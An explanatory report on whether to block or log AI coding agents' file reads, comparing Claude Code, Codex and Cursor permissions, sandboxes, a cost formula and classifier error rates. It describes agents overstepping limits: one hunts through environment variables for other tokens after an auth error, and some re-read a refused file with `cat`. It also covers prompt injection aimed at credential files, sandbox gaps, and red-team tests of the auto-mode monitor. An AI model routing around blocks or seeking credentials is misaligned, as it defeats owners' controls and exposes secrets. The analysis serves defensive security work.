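# Auditing versus blocking file reads by AI agents

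## Reading a file, and the ways a policy can respond

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as tools that open files or run commands. Many agents now work directly on a person's computer or a company's servers. Coding agents, which write and test software, are the most common kind, and they read many files as they work. Some of those files contain private data about customers, patients or staff, or credentials, also called secrets. Credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that give whoever holds them access to a system.

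Whoever runs an AI agent can respond to its file reads in two broad ways. Blocking refuses a read before it happens, which can prevent a loss but also stops work that needs the file. Auditing allows the read and records it for someone to review later. This doesn't interrupt the work, but its value depends on how much harm a reviewer can still prevent once the agent has the contents. Several other policies fall between these two, and choosing among them starts with understanding what physically happens during a read.

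### How a file reaches the model

A model cannot open a file by itself. It generates text, some of which requests the use of a tool. A separate program, the harness, executes those requests and applies the user's permission rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. The model responds with a request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without requesting a tool.

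The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the file's contents leave the computer at this point. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. Bolin explains that this is partly so that OpenAI need not store it between requests. A password that the model reads at the fifth step is therefore sent again at every later step, until the session ends or the harness condenses the history.

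Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves a further copy when it reads a file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, file contents and command output enter the context window, the text the model works from at each step, and the harness also writes every tool result to a plain-text transcript on the user's disk. The transcript is kept for 30 days by default, which is also the standard period for which Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data, according to its *Data usage* page. Some customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing, but its Fable models require retention by default, according to *Zero data retention*.

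How the agent reads a file also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) distinguishes a harness's built-in file tools from its shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands. The harness implements the built-in tools, so it receives the path the model requested and can check it against a rule. A shell command opens files on its own, and a harness that inspects only the command's text does not detect which ones. The paper gives the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a program. If the program depends on a malicious package, the package's build script can silently read the user's SSH key, the file used to log in to other machines.

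In that example, the key never has to pass through the model. But a secret can enter the model's context without a file read. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points to credentials that a program prints to the screen or that pass through environment variables, the named values an operating system gives a program when it starts. A policy on file reads therefore controls only some of the ways a secret can reach the model.

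### From a read to a loss

Reading a secret does no harm on its own. When an agent reads a file containing a secret, the secret enters its context, and a later action may use it or pass it on. The loss comes when someone, or the agent itself, then uses the access in a way the owner never allowed. Exposure means that a secret has reached a place where it should not be, whether or not anyone has misused it.

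An agent can pass on secrets from a file even when no attacker is involved and the user asked for every step. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a task in which the user asks an agent to read a project's environment file, summarise the configuration in a Google Doc, and email the link to the operations team. The environment file contains credentials, so the summary may contain them too. The paper notes that secrets can also end up in the arguments of later tool calls, in a log file that stores those arguments unredacted, or in the agent's persistent memory, where a second agent in the same workspace can pick them up while working on a different task for a different user.

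Most credentials work for anyone who has them. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the agent, the programs it starts and other software on the machine can all read them, and they work from anywhere. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, which found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. It adds that the service that receives a credential cannot tell an agent's actions from those of the human whose credential the agent uses. An investigator who has only the service's records will see little more than a valid login.

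After a credential is exposed, its owner can still rotate it, which means replacing it and cancelling the old one so that every leaked copy becomes useless. But someone has to notice the exposure first. Companies often scan their code repositories for leaked keys, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that such scanning examines stored files, while an agent may leak a secret through temporary output that nobody keeps. In those cases, a record of the original read may be the only sign that the credential needs replacing.

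### Mistakes, overeager actions and prompt injection

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes as one cause of dangerous actions. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. File searches can go wrong in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues record a case in which a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the entire home directory.

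An action is overeager when the agent takes it to finish the task but it goes beyond what the user authorised. In one example from Anthropic's own incident log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats such behaviour as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, since an agent can complete the task and still do damage along the way. Users seldom list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it.

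In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file in a repository, to redirect the agent. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls this the primary threat to coding agents and lists likely targets, including project files full of service tokens and the directory that holds SSH keys. The attack involves two reads, first of the hostile text and then of the secret.

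Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, but wrote in the same post that it did not currently see this in practice. The same file is opened whatever the cause, so the cause matters less for a policy on reads than for what a reviewer should look for afterwards. A mistaken or overeager read tends to be visible in the agent's transcript, whereas a malicious build script may leave only the name of the command that started it.

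### Why reads differ from writes

A harness can often undo an agent's write to a file. Claude Code, for example, copies each file before editing it so the user can return to the earlier version. File reads don't modify state, so Anthropic's auto mode allows them without further checks.

Reads also make up most of an agent's work. Anthropic describes Claude Code fixing failing tests by running them, reading the errors, and finding and reading the relevant source files, all before its first edit. Some of the files are outside the project, because programs read settings from the user's home directory. A policy strict enough to block every dangerous read will also block many ordinary ones.

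Reads, however, are usually harder to undo than writes. Zhong and colleagues write, "Once an agent reads a secret, it cannot unread it." A company can let an agent edit freely, review the changes in the evening and discard the bad ones, but it cannot discard a disclosure in the same way. It can only make the disclosed information useless, which works for credentials but not for most other data. A database password can be replaced in minutes, while a patient's diagnosis or a customer list cannot be replaced. Reviewing reads afterwards is therefore easier to justify for files of keys than for files of personal data, provided the review comes quickly, even though keys are the files that people most want to block.

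### Refusing, asking, logging, restricting and substituting

The simplest response is to block the read with a deny rule, which names a file or path that the harness will refuse to read. How well this works depends on what enforces the rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's deny rules cover the built-in file tools and shell commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Blocking the script requires a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a running command can read, write or connect to.

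A policy can instead require a person's approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode reads files inside the project directory without a prompt and asks about paths outside it. Asking lets the decision reflect what the user wants today, which no fixed rule contains. It also takes the user's attention, and people who see many prompts start approving them by habit.

An allow-and-log policy permits the read and records it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, and an *audit trail* as a record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation. Logging produces an audit log, but auditing also requires someone to review it. An investigation needs an audit trail that links the read to later actions.

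Many systems simply allow reads, but this is an audit-based policy only if the harness keeps a record that someone can review. Without one, the policy relies on trust. A record that nobody opens is hardly better, though it may help after a loss. The record also needs to be complete. *Overeager Coding Agents* makes complete coverage a condition of a fair test, since "an action the observer misses is also missed by the verdict", and the same holds for a company's log. Each entry should identify the read by path, time and session, but leave out the file's contents, because storing them creates another exposure.

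A policy can also allow the read and restrict what follows, mainly through egress control, which limits the outside hosts a program may send data to. NVIDIA's security team treats egress control as mandatory but only recommends blocking reads outside the project. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists sending secrets to an outside party among the actions that the automatic checker should never approve. Any such checker has a false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions it wrongly blocks, and a false-negative rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through. Egress control does not stop an agent from misusing a credential on a host that the policy permits.

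The last option is to give the agent a placeholder credential, a dummy value that a trusted program swaps for the real secret on approved requests. The agent can then read the file freely because the file contains no real secret. NVIDIA recommends a similar arrangement, in which a broker issues short-lived tokens for each task. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* still lists designs in which agents never hold long-lived secrets among open research directions.

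A policy can combine these responses. NVIDIA's scheme sets a company-wide list of forbidden paths that no user can override, and lets agents read and write freely inside the project except for configuration files. It also permits named exceptions, such as one particular SSH key, and sends everything else to a person.

### A break-even rule

A small calculation shows when refusing a read is better than logging it. It uses the standard decision-theory rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, which Elkan (2001) states for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Access control researchers have made similar arguments for years. Molloy, Dickens and colleagues, in *Risk-Based Access Control Decisions Under Uncertainty*, study decisions that a system must make without certainty about the outcome. *An approach to access control under uncertainty* uses health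 care as its example and describes the two relevant errors: a fixed policy refuses legitimate requests that no administrator foresaw, and people with proper permissions sometimes misuse them.

Take a class of reads, such as all reads of environment files by agents in one company, and define five quantities:

- m is the share of reads in the class that lead to harm.
- H is the loss when harm occurs.
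- r is the share of that loss that logging and review avert.
- a is the cost of logging and reviewing one read.
- c is the cost of refusing one legitimate read.

Allow-and-log costs a on every read, plus the part of the loss that review fails to avert, for an average of a + m(1 − r)H. Assume that a refusal prevents the loss entirely. Refusing then costs c on each legitimate read and nothing on the harmful ones, for an average of (1 − m)c. Refusing is cheaper when the first sum exceeds the second, which rearranges to

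m > (c − a) / ((1 − r)H + c).

Silently allowing the read costs mH on average, so by a similar comparison, logging is better when m exceeds a / (rH). The table shows both thresholds for two invented cases, with costs that can be read as dollars.

| Illustrative case | c | a | r | H | Logging beats silent allowing above | Refusing beats logging above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate loss, useful review | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 harmful read in 500,000 | about 1 in 2,500 |
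| Severe loss, weak review | 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 million | about 1 in 400,000 |

The refusal threshold is low in both cases: 1.99 divided by 5,002 in the first and 1.99 divided by 800,002 in the second. Between the two thresholds in each row, logging is the cheapest of the three policies. When a secret is valuable and review catches little, even a very small chance of misuse justifies a block, so a general sense that the agent nearly always behaves well is not enough to decide against one.

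Better review makes logging the better choice in more cases. If r is 0.9 in the first case, the refusal threshold rises to about 1 in 500. Restricting what an agent can do after the read lowers m instead. Suppose 1 read in 1,000 leads to harm, so that the first case favours refusal. An egress control that stops three quarters of that harm lowers m to 1 in 4,000 and makes logging cheaper, before counting the cost of the control. If a company's rules require rotating a key every time an agent reads it, the cost of rotation belongs in a. Once a exceeds c, the formula favours refusal whatever the value of m.

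The hardest quantity to obtain is m. Published rates of overeager behaviour come from tests designed to provoke it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs in which removing an explicit statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks across 10,000 runs. Neither figure is a rate per read or describes ordinary working conditions. The increase in the first experiment suggests that m depends heavily on how people phrase their requests, so a company would have to measure its own. A team that watched 7,500 independent reads and saw no harm could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that m is below about 1 in 2,500. For the second case, it would need to watch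 about 1.2 million reads.

The rule also assumes that a refusal stops the read, but often it does not. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents that were refused by the built-in read tool and then printed the same file with `cat`. Let q be the share of the loss that a refusal prevents, and suppose that nobody reviews the reads that get past it. The threshold becomes (c − a) / ((q − r)H + c). With q at 0.8 in the first case, the threshold rises from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 1,500. If q falls to the level of r, refusing is worthwhile only when nearly every read in the class is harmful.

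Even that correction treats reads as separate events, but an agent continues its task after a refusal. It may ask the user, which is the good outcome, or search for a different credential, as in Anthropic's incident. The user may tire of refusals and turn the protection off. Anthropic's auto mode returns each refusal with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block, but that instruction is only text, and Zhong and colleagues also found models ignoring explicit instructions. A workaround can weaken the record as well as bypass the block, because the built-in tool would have logged a request for a named file, while a script that opens the same file may leave only the script's name.

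## Claude Code: most reads allowed, later actions checked

By default, Claude Code can open nearly any file its user can open. Anthropic's main safeguard is to check the agent's later attempts to run commands or send data out. Users and companies can also restrict reads, but they must turn on almost all of those restrictions themselves.

### What the agent can read by default

The permission mode determines which actions need the user's approval, and its default changed during 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation in late November, from version 2.1.283 sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. In this mode a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Earlier versions started in auto mode only on individual and Team subscriptions. Unattended scripted runs still start in manual mode, in which Claude Code asks the user before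 most edits and commands, as do sessions in organisations that apply Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

In auto mode, Claude Code reads files inside and outside the project without a prompt, with two exceptions. It always prompts before reading from a network path, which can contact another computer. It also asks once, the first time the agent uses a built-in file tool on a path outside the working directories, which are the folder where the session started and any the user has added. The user can allow all such reads from then on, refuse them all, or decide only about this one. Scripted runs and background sessions skip this one-time question and read the file.

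In manual mode, the prompt about outside paths applies to the built-in file tools. But in every mode, a fixed set of read-only shell commands, including `cat` and `grep`, runs without a prompt by default.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and does not run on native Windows. When it is on, the agent's shell commands can write only to the working directories and a temporary folder, and can reach only approved hosts. They can still read almost every file on the computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so an SSH key or a cloud provider's credentials file stays readable until someone names it in the settings.

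### The settings that restrict reads

Besides deny rules, users have two main ways to restrict reads. A credential entry in the sandbox settings can hide a file from sandboxed commands, remove an environment variable before each command runs, or mask a credential with a placeholder. The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` blocks all reads outside the project. It requires version 2.1.257 or later and is unset by default, but answering the first-read question with a permanent no also turns it on.

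These settings cover different routes to the same file:

| Setting | Built-in file tools | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Read deny rule, sandbox off | Refuses the read | Refuses recognised commands that name the file, such as `cat`; does not cover recursive searches or scripts |
| Read deny rule, sandbox on | Refuses the read | Also blocks every sandboxed command |
| Credential deny entry, sandbox on | No effect | Blocks every sandboxed command |
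| Block on reads outside the working directories | Refuses the read | With the sandbox on, blocks the home directory and other user folders; with it off, asks the user about file-reading commands and commands it cannot trace |

According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake, which concerns the third row, is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The built-in Read tool runs outside the sandbox, so Claude can still use it to read a key file that a user has hidden only in the sandbox settings. A deny rule is the better starting point because Claude Code copies Read deny rules into the sandbox's list but does not copy sandbox entries into the deny rules.

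Even so, the deny rule depends on the sandbox to enforce it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also retry it outside, subject to the permission mode. Anthropic provides settings that disable both behaviours, and an administrator can enforce these settings across a company.

The block on outside reads also doesn't protect secrets inside the project. An environment file in the project folder needs its own deny rule. With that rule in place, Claude Code leaves the file out of search results and refuses to edit it, even when the task is to fix the configuration.

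A deny rule applies in every permission mode, including the one that skips nearly all prompts, and a more specific allow rule cannot override it. An instruction typed into the conversation is less reliable. In auto mode, the classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but it reads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long history. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

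### What record a read leaves

Claude Code records reads in the plain-text transcript described earlier. The transcript is a poor audit log because it stores the file contents as well as a record of the read, and Anthropic warns that only the operating system's file permissions protect it.

The transcript sits on the user's own machine and lasts only 30 days by default, so a company that discovers a misused key after six weeks may have nothing left to examine. In auto mode, the classifier gives session transcripts some protection by blocking the agent from writing to them, but it does not block the agent from reading them.

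Companies can collect a central record of Claude Code's tool activity on local machines by exporting it as event logs, but Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, describes this export as opt-in. In cloud sessions on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic logs all operations for audit. An ordinary local installation allows and logs reads, but nobody audits them unless someone goes through the transcripts.

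### How auto mode handles an action

Each action passes through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies decides:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule refuses the action and an allow rule approves it. Allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as one covering every Python command, lapse while auto mode is on.
2. Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits inside the working directories, apart from edits to some protected files and the first outside read. A fixed list of approved tools covers file reads, text searches, file-name searches and code navigation.
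3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude Code returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking for approval.

The classifier works in two stages. Anthropic describes the first as a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

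Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions, except for file reads and searches, which it now leaves out. It does not send the agent's explanations or the contents of any other file. A separate probe scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions, but not for secrets. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context.

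Anthropic's rules on secrets treat using a credential differently from searching for one. By default, the agent may read an environment file and send a credential to the service it belongs to. The classifier blocks the agent from scanning credential stores for usable tokens. Anthropic objected to the token search recorded in its incident log because those tokens might belong to a different task. The classifier also blocks requests for a cloud machine's own credentials, and commits that contain material from sensitive files unless the user named both the source and the destination.

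The classifier considers where data is going as well as what it is. By default, it trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories configured when the session started. It also checks whether a repository is public or private, since a push that is routine for a private repository could leak code if the repository is public. A user's approval in the conversation is not enough to allow sending secrets or code to an outside party. According to Anthropic, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

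One rule fits awkwardly with allowing most reads. The classifier blocks commands that print a live credential into the transcript, which Anthropic's rules treat as an exposure. But a permitted read of an environment file, which the rules treat as ordinary work, puts the same credential there.

### Why the check comes after the read

One argument for this design is that a read alone reveals little about its purpose. An agent may open an environment file to fix a database setting or because of an instruction on a hostile web page, and the read looks the same. The next action is easier to judge. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to post the environment file to a web address, and the agent tries to obey. The classifier never receives the hostile file, but it can block the request simply because the user did not ask the agent to post anything there. The same test works whether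 the cause was a mistake, an overeager agent or an attack.

Leaving out file contents also protects the classifier, because hostile text in a file cannot reach it directly. Leaving out the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

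Each separate review sends part of the conversation to a model, which costs money and delays the action. Reads make up most of an agent's work, so exempting them also avoids most of that expense and delay.

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this design. Because the classifier does not see tool results, it cannot determine where a value came from. If the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

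A more basic objection is that reading a file can itself cause harm. By the time the classifier judges the next action, the file's contents have already gone to the model's provider. If the file holds patient records that the owner had no right to send there, the classifier is too late to prevent the violation.

### How often the classifier errs

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first consisted of 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The second consisted of 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third consisted of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, such as web requests containing sensitive data and pushes to untrusted repositories, many of them disguised.

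| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic accepts this because people would abandon a checker that constantly interrupted them. A wrongful block usually means one retry, while a missed theft may do much more harm, so a company with valuable secrets might prefer the first stage's results, with more false alarms and fewer misses.

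The 17% figure comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval). The set contains only actions that somebody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. These tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default is now Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

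None of the three sets measures harm from reads, because the classifier does not judge reads. The results can still be used in the break-even calculation from the previous section. Suppose that 1 read in 1,000 would lead to harm if nothing checked the agent's later actions, that every such harm requires an action the classifier reviews, and that the classifier misses 17% of these actions. Then about 1 read in 5,900 would lead to harm.

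In the moderate example, refusing beats logging only when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 2,500. The risk is now below that, so allowing the read is the better choice. If nobody reviews the log, the threshold drops to about 1 in 5,000. Allowing the read is then only slightly better, and a true miss rate of 30% would make refusing better. In the severe example, the threshold is 1 in 400,000, and refusing is still better with the classifier. Logging would be better only if fewer than about 1 in 68,000 reads led to harm before any check.

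Two outside firms later tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses, so these rates are not estimates of how often the classifier misses attacks in ordinary use.

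Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the extra safeguards switched off. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

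### What asking people achieves

The alternative is to ask the user, but Anthropic's figures suggest that frequent prompts don't protect users well. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, then reported 97% in August 2026. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they look closely when a question covers a whole piece of work.

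As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts. Claude Code saves users' permanent approvals in a settings file, and some saved approvals have contained secrets.

Anthropic then tested people directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

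The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, testers blocked 6 that it allowed, and neither blocked the remaining 110. Fatigue accounts for part of the gap. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

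The gap is too large for modest design flaws to explain, but the study probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because a tester in a borrowed environment has little to lose by approving a bad command. The study also reports no false-positive rate for either side, so it doesn't show how much harmless work each would have stopped. Its dangerous items were commands, and it did not test whether people would notice a request to read a file of keys.

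Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to data use. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, so the classifier may not have caused the difference. Anthropic ran or commissioned every test described here, and the results favour its own product.

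These findings are strongest as evidence against asking the user to approve each file read. A developer who must approve dozens of reads an hour will probably treat them as the testers treated commands late in a session. Claude Code's single question about reads outside the project avoids that repetition and comes when the user may still be paying attention. But the user must then decide about every outside file at once, before knowing which ones the agent will try to read.

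## Codex and Cursor: refusing reads by file path

With deny rules written in advance, an agent doesn't have to ask the user about each file. Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, both support such rules but refuse few reads until someone writes the rules.

### What the two products allow by default

According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the agent can by default read files outside the workspace (the project folder) without approval. Since version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, users can switch to a setting that asks before each outside read and shows the full path. Administrators on Enterprise plans can impose it on a whole team. The setting has no effect in the mode that runs every tool call without checks. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, sandboxed commands can always read the directory that holds SSH keys by default, but under the stricter setting they can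 read only the list of known servers in that directory.

By default, Codex's sandbox turns off network access and limits writes to the workspace, which includes temporary folders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists edits outside the workspace and network access as actions that need approval, but not reads. OpenAI's *Permissions* offers a separate sample configuration for users who want to deny reads of the rest of the disk, which implies that the standard configuration allows them. Codex can send approval requests to a second model that checks for credential probing, but ordinary reads never reach that model because they need no approval. Codex's event export is also off by default, so a company that allows these reads gets no central record of them until it turns the export on.

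Claude Code's sandbox has the same broad default, and so does the sandbox in Zed, another code editor, according to Zed's *Sandboxing*. All four products restrict commands' file writes and network connections much more tightly than their file reads.

### A Codex permission profile, line by line

A permission profile is a named set of file and network rules for the commands that Codex runs on the user's machine. OpenAI still labelled the feature a beta in July 2026. A profile can set each path to `read`, which allows reading, `write`, which allows reading and changing, or `deny`, which blocks both.

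When rules overlap, the one with the more specific path applies. If two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write` and `write` overrides `read`. A profile can therefore deny the user's Documents folder and allow access to one folder inside it. Claude Code does not permit such exceptions to its deny rules.

The example below is for an invented project called `billing` and uses settings from OpenAI's documentation.

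| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `default_permissions = "billing"` | Makes `billing` the profile that Codex applies by default |
| `[permissions.billing]` | Begins the profile |
| `extends = ":workspace"` | Copies a built-in profile that allows writes in the project and temporary folders, and keeps the project's Codex settings read-only |
| `[permissions.billing.filesystem]` | Begins the file rules |
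| `glob_scan_max_depth = 3` | Limits how many folder levels Codex searches for files that match a pattern |
| `":root" = "deny"` | Denies the whole disk |
| `":minimal" = "read"` | Reopens the system folders that common tools need |
| `[permissions.billing.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]` | Begins the rules for files inside the project |
| `"**/*.env" = "deny"` | Denies files whose names end in `.env`, in any subfolder |
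| `[permissions.billing.network]` | Begins the network rules |
| `enabled = true` | Turns on network access for commands |
| `[permissions.billing.network.domains]` | Begins the list of hosts |
| `"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"` | Permits one host, a public library of JavaScript packages |

The project stays writable because the profile's inherited rule for the project folder is more specific than the rule for the whole disk.

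Outside the project, this profile denies everything except a short list, so it blocks even key files that nobody thought to name. Inside the project, it allows everything except files that match a pattern, so a secret in a file with another name stays readable. For example, the pattern misses `.env.local`, a common name for a developer's personal settings file, because it does not end in `.env`.

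The depth limit creates a second gap. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts and then blocks the ones it found. Searching every folder of a large project takes time, so OpenAI tells users to cap the depth or write a separate pattern for each level. A matching file below the cap stays readable.

The operating system applies the rules to the command and to every program it starts, so it blocks a Python script from reading a denied file just as it blocks `cat`. If the computer cannot enforce a profile, Codex refuses to run the command. This is safer than Claude Code's default, which is to run commands unsandboxed when its sandbox cannot start. But profiles do not govern outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, or commands the user has approved to run outside the sandbox. Codex also ignores the default profile and its deny rules if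 any configuration file it loads still has a `sandbox_mode` line from the older settings, unless an administrator has enforced profiles.

Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer, however it was configured. OpenAI's later documentation describes rules that should prevent this. A team that depends on these rules can test them in a minute by trying to open a dummy secret with Codex's command for running a program under a chosen profile.

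### Cursor's ignore file

Cursor users list protected files in `.cursorignore`, a text file of paths and patterns in the project folder. Two separate layers enforce the list, as a Cursor employee explained in the forum thread *Clarification request*. Cursor's built-in tools for reading, searching, editing and listing files check the list, and the sandbox blocks shell commands from accessing the files on it. Both layers also stop the agent from editing the list.

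Cursor's sandbox works differently on each operating system. On Linux, Cursor covers each ignored file with an empty one that has no permissions, so no program in the sandbox can open the file. On macOS, Cursor passes the rules to Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, which refuses attempts to read ignored files. On Windows, Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside Microsoft's Linux environment, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland and colleagues, 2026).

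| How the agent reaches an ignored file | Blocked? |
|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Yes, in any folder |
| Sandboxed command in a Git repository | Yes, at the file's path in the project |
| Sandboxed command in a folder that is not a Git repository | No |
| Command running outside the sandbox | No |
| Outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol | No |

A user reported the gap for folders without Git in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, and a Cursor employee confirmed that this was expected. Without a repository to mark the boundary, Cursor might have to search a whole home directory for ignored files before running a command. Turning the folder into a repository fixes this. The user accepted the reason but objected that the protection fails silently, and proposed that the sandbox should refuse to start and explain why. That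 is the better design, because people who write an ignore file will assume it works.

Commands that the user has approved in advance run outside the sandbox. When a sandboxed command fails because of a restriction, the agent can run it again outside the sandbox after a second model reviews the request. That model may therefore decide whether a refused read goes ahead, and Cursor warns that it sometimes allows calls that the user would have blocked.

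Users can also mistakenly believe that they have a rule. Most projects list their secrets files in `.gitignore`, which tells Git not to store them. According to Cursor's help page *Ignore files*, Cursor already ignores `.env` files and whatever Git ignores. But in the thread *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, an employee explained that those lists affect only indexing, the catalogue that Cursor builds for searching, and that blocking the agent requires `.cursorignore`. In *Security Issue*, FrankieSimon (2026) described putting a fake secret in a file that Git ignored, then asking for a small program that used an API key, without mentioning the file. Nothing stopped the agent from reading the file and printing its contents.

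Blocking a file also leaves other copies of its contents readable. If someone once committed the file, the repository's history still holds that version, and Cursor's sandbox did not cover it when a user raised the problem in *Sandbox .cursorignore bypass*. The Cursor employee who replied called this a gap and recommended treating the ignore file and sandbox as "a strong guardrail rather than a hard boundary". The employee also advised keeping the most sensitive values out of committed history.

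### What a refusal gains and what it costs

Only refusing the read keeps a file's secrets out of the model's context, because logging and egress control act too late. A refusal also works whatever the agent's reason for opening the file, and even if nobody reviews the logs. These are strong arguments for refusing reads of personal data, which can't be replaced after a leak.

The main difficulty is knowing where the secrets are. OpenAI recommends exact paths for stable locations, such as the SSH directory, and patterns for files whose location varies between projects. Both work only if secrets sit in files with recognisable names, so they miss a key that a developer pasted into a script or a page of notes.

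Legitimate programs also need credentials. In the thread *Agent Sandbox missing certain files*, a user described a Python script that loads its settings from an environment file and fails inside Cursor's sandbox. The user wanted to run it without approving it each time. The sandbox cannot allow this and still protect the file, because the script and an agent printing the file's contents are both programs opening it.

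Suppose that refusing a needed environment file costs 20 dollars of a developer's time, rather than the 2 dollars assumed earlier. Under the break-even rule, the chance of harm that justifies a refusal in the moderate case then rises from about 1 in 2,500 reads to about 1 in 250. Refusing a file that the agent's work never requires, by contrast, costs almost nothing. Koda, a small open-source agent, denies sandboxed commands access to its own stored API keys because, according to its documentation, the commands have no legitimate use for them. It leaves other credentials readable.

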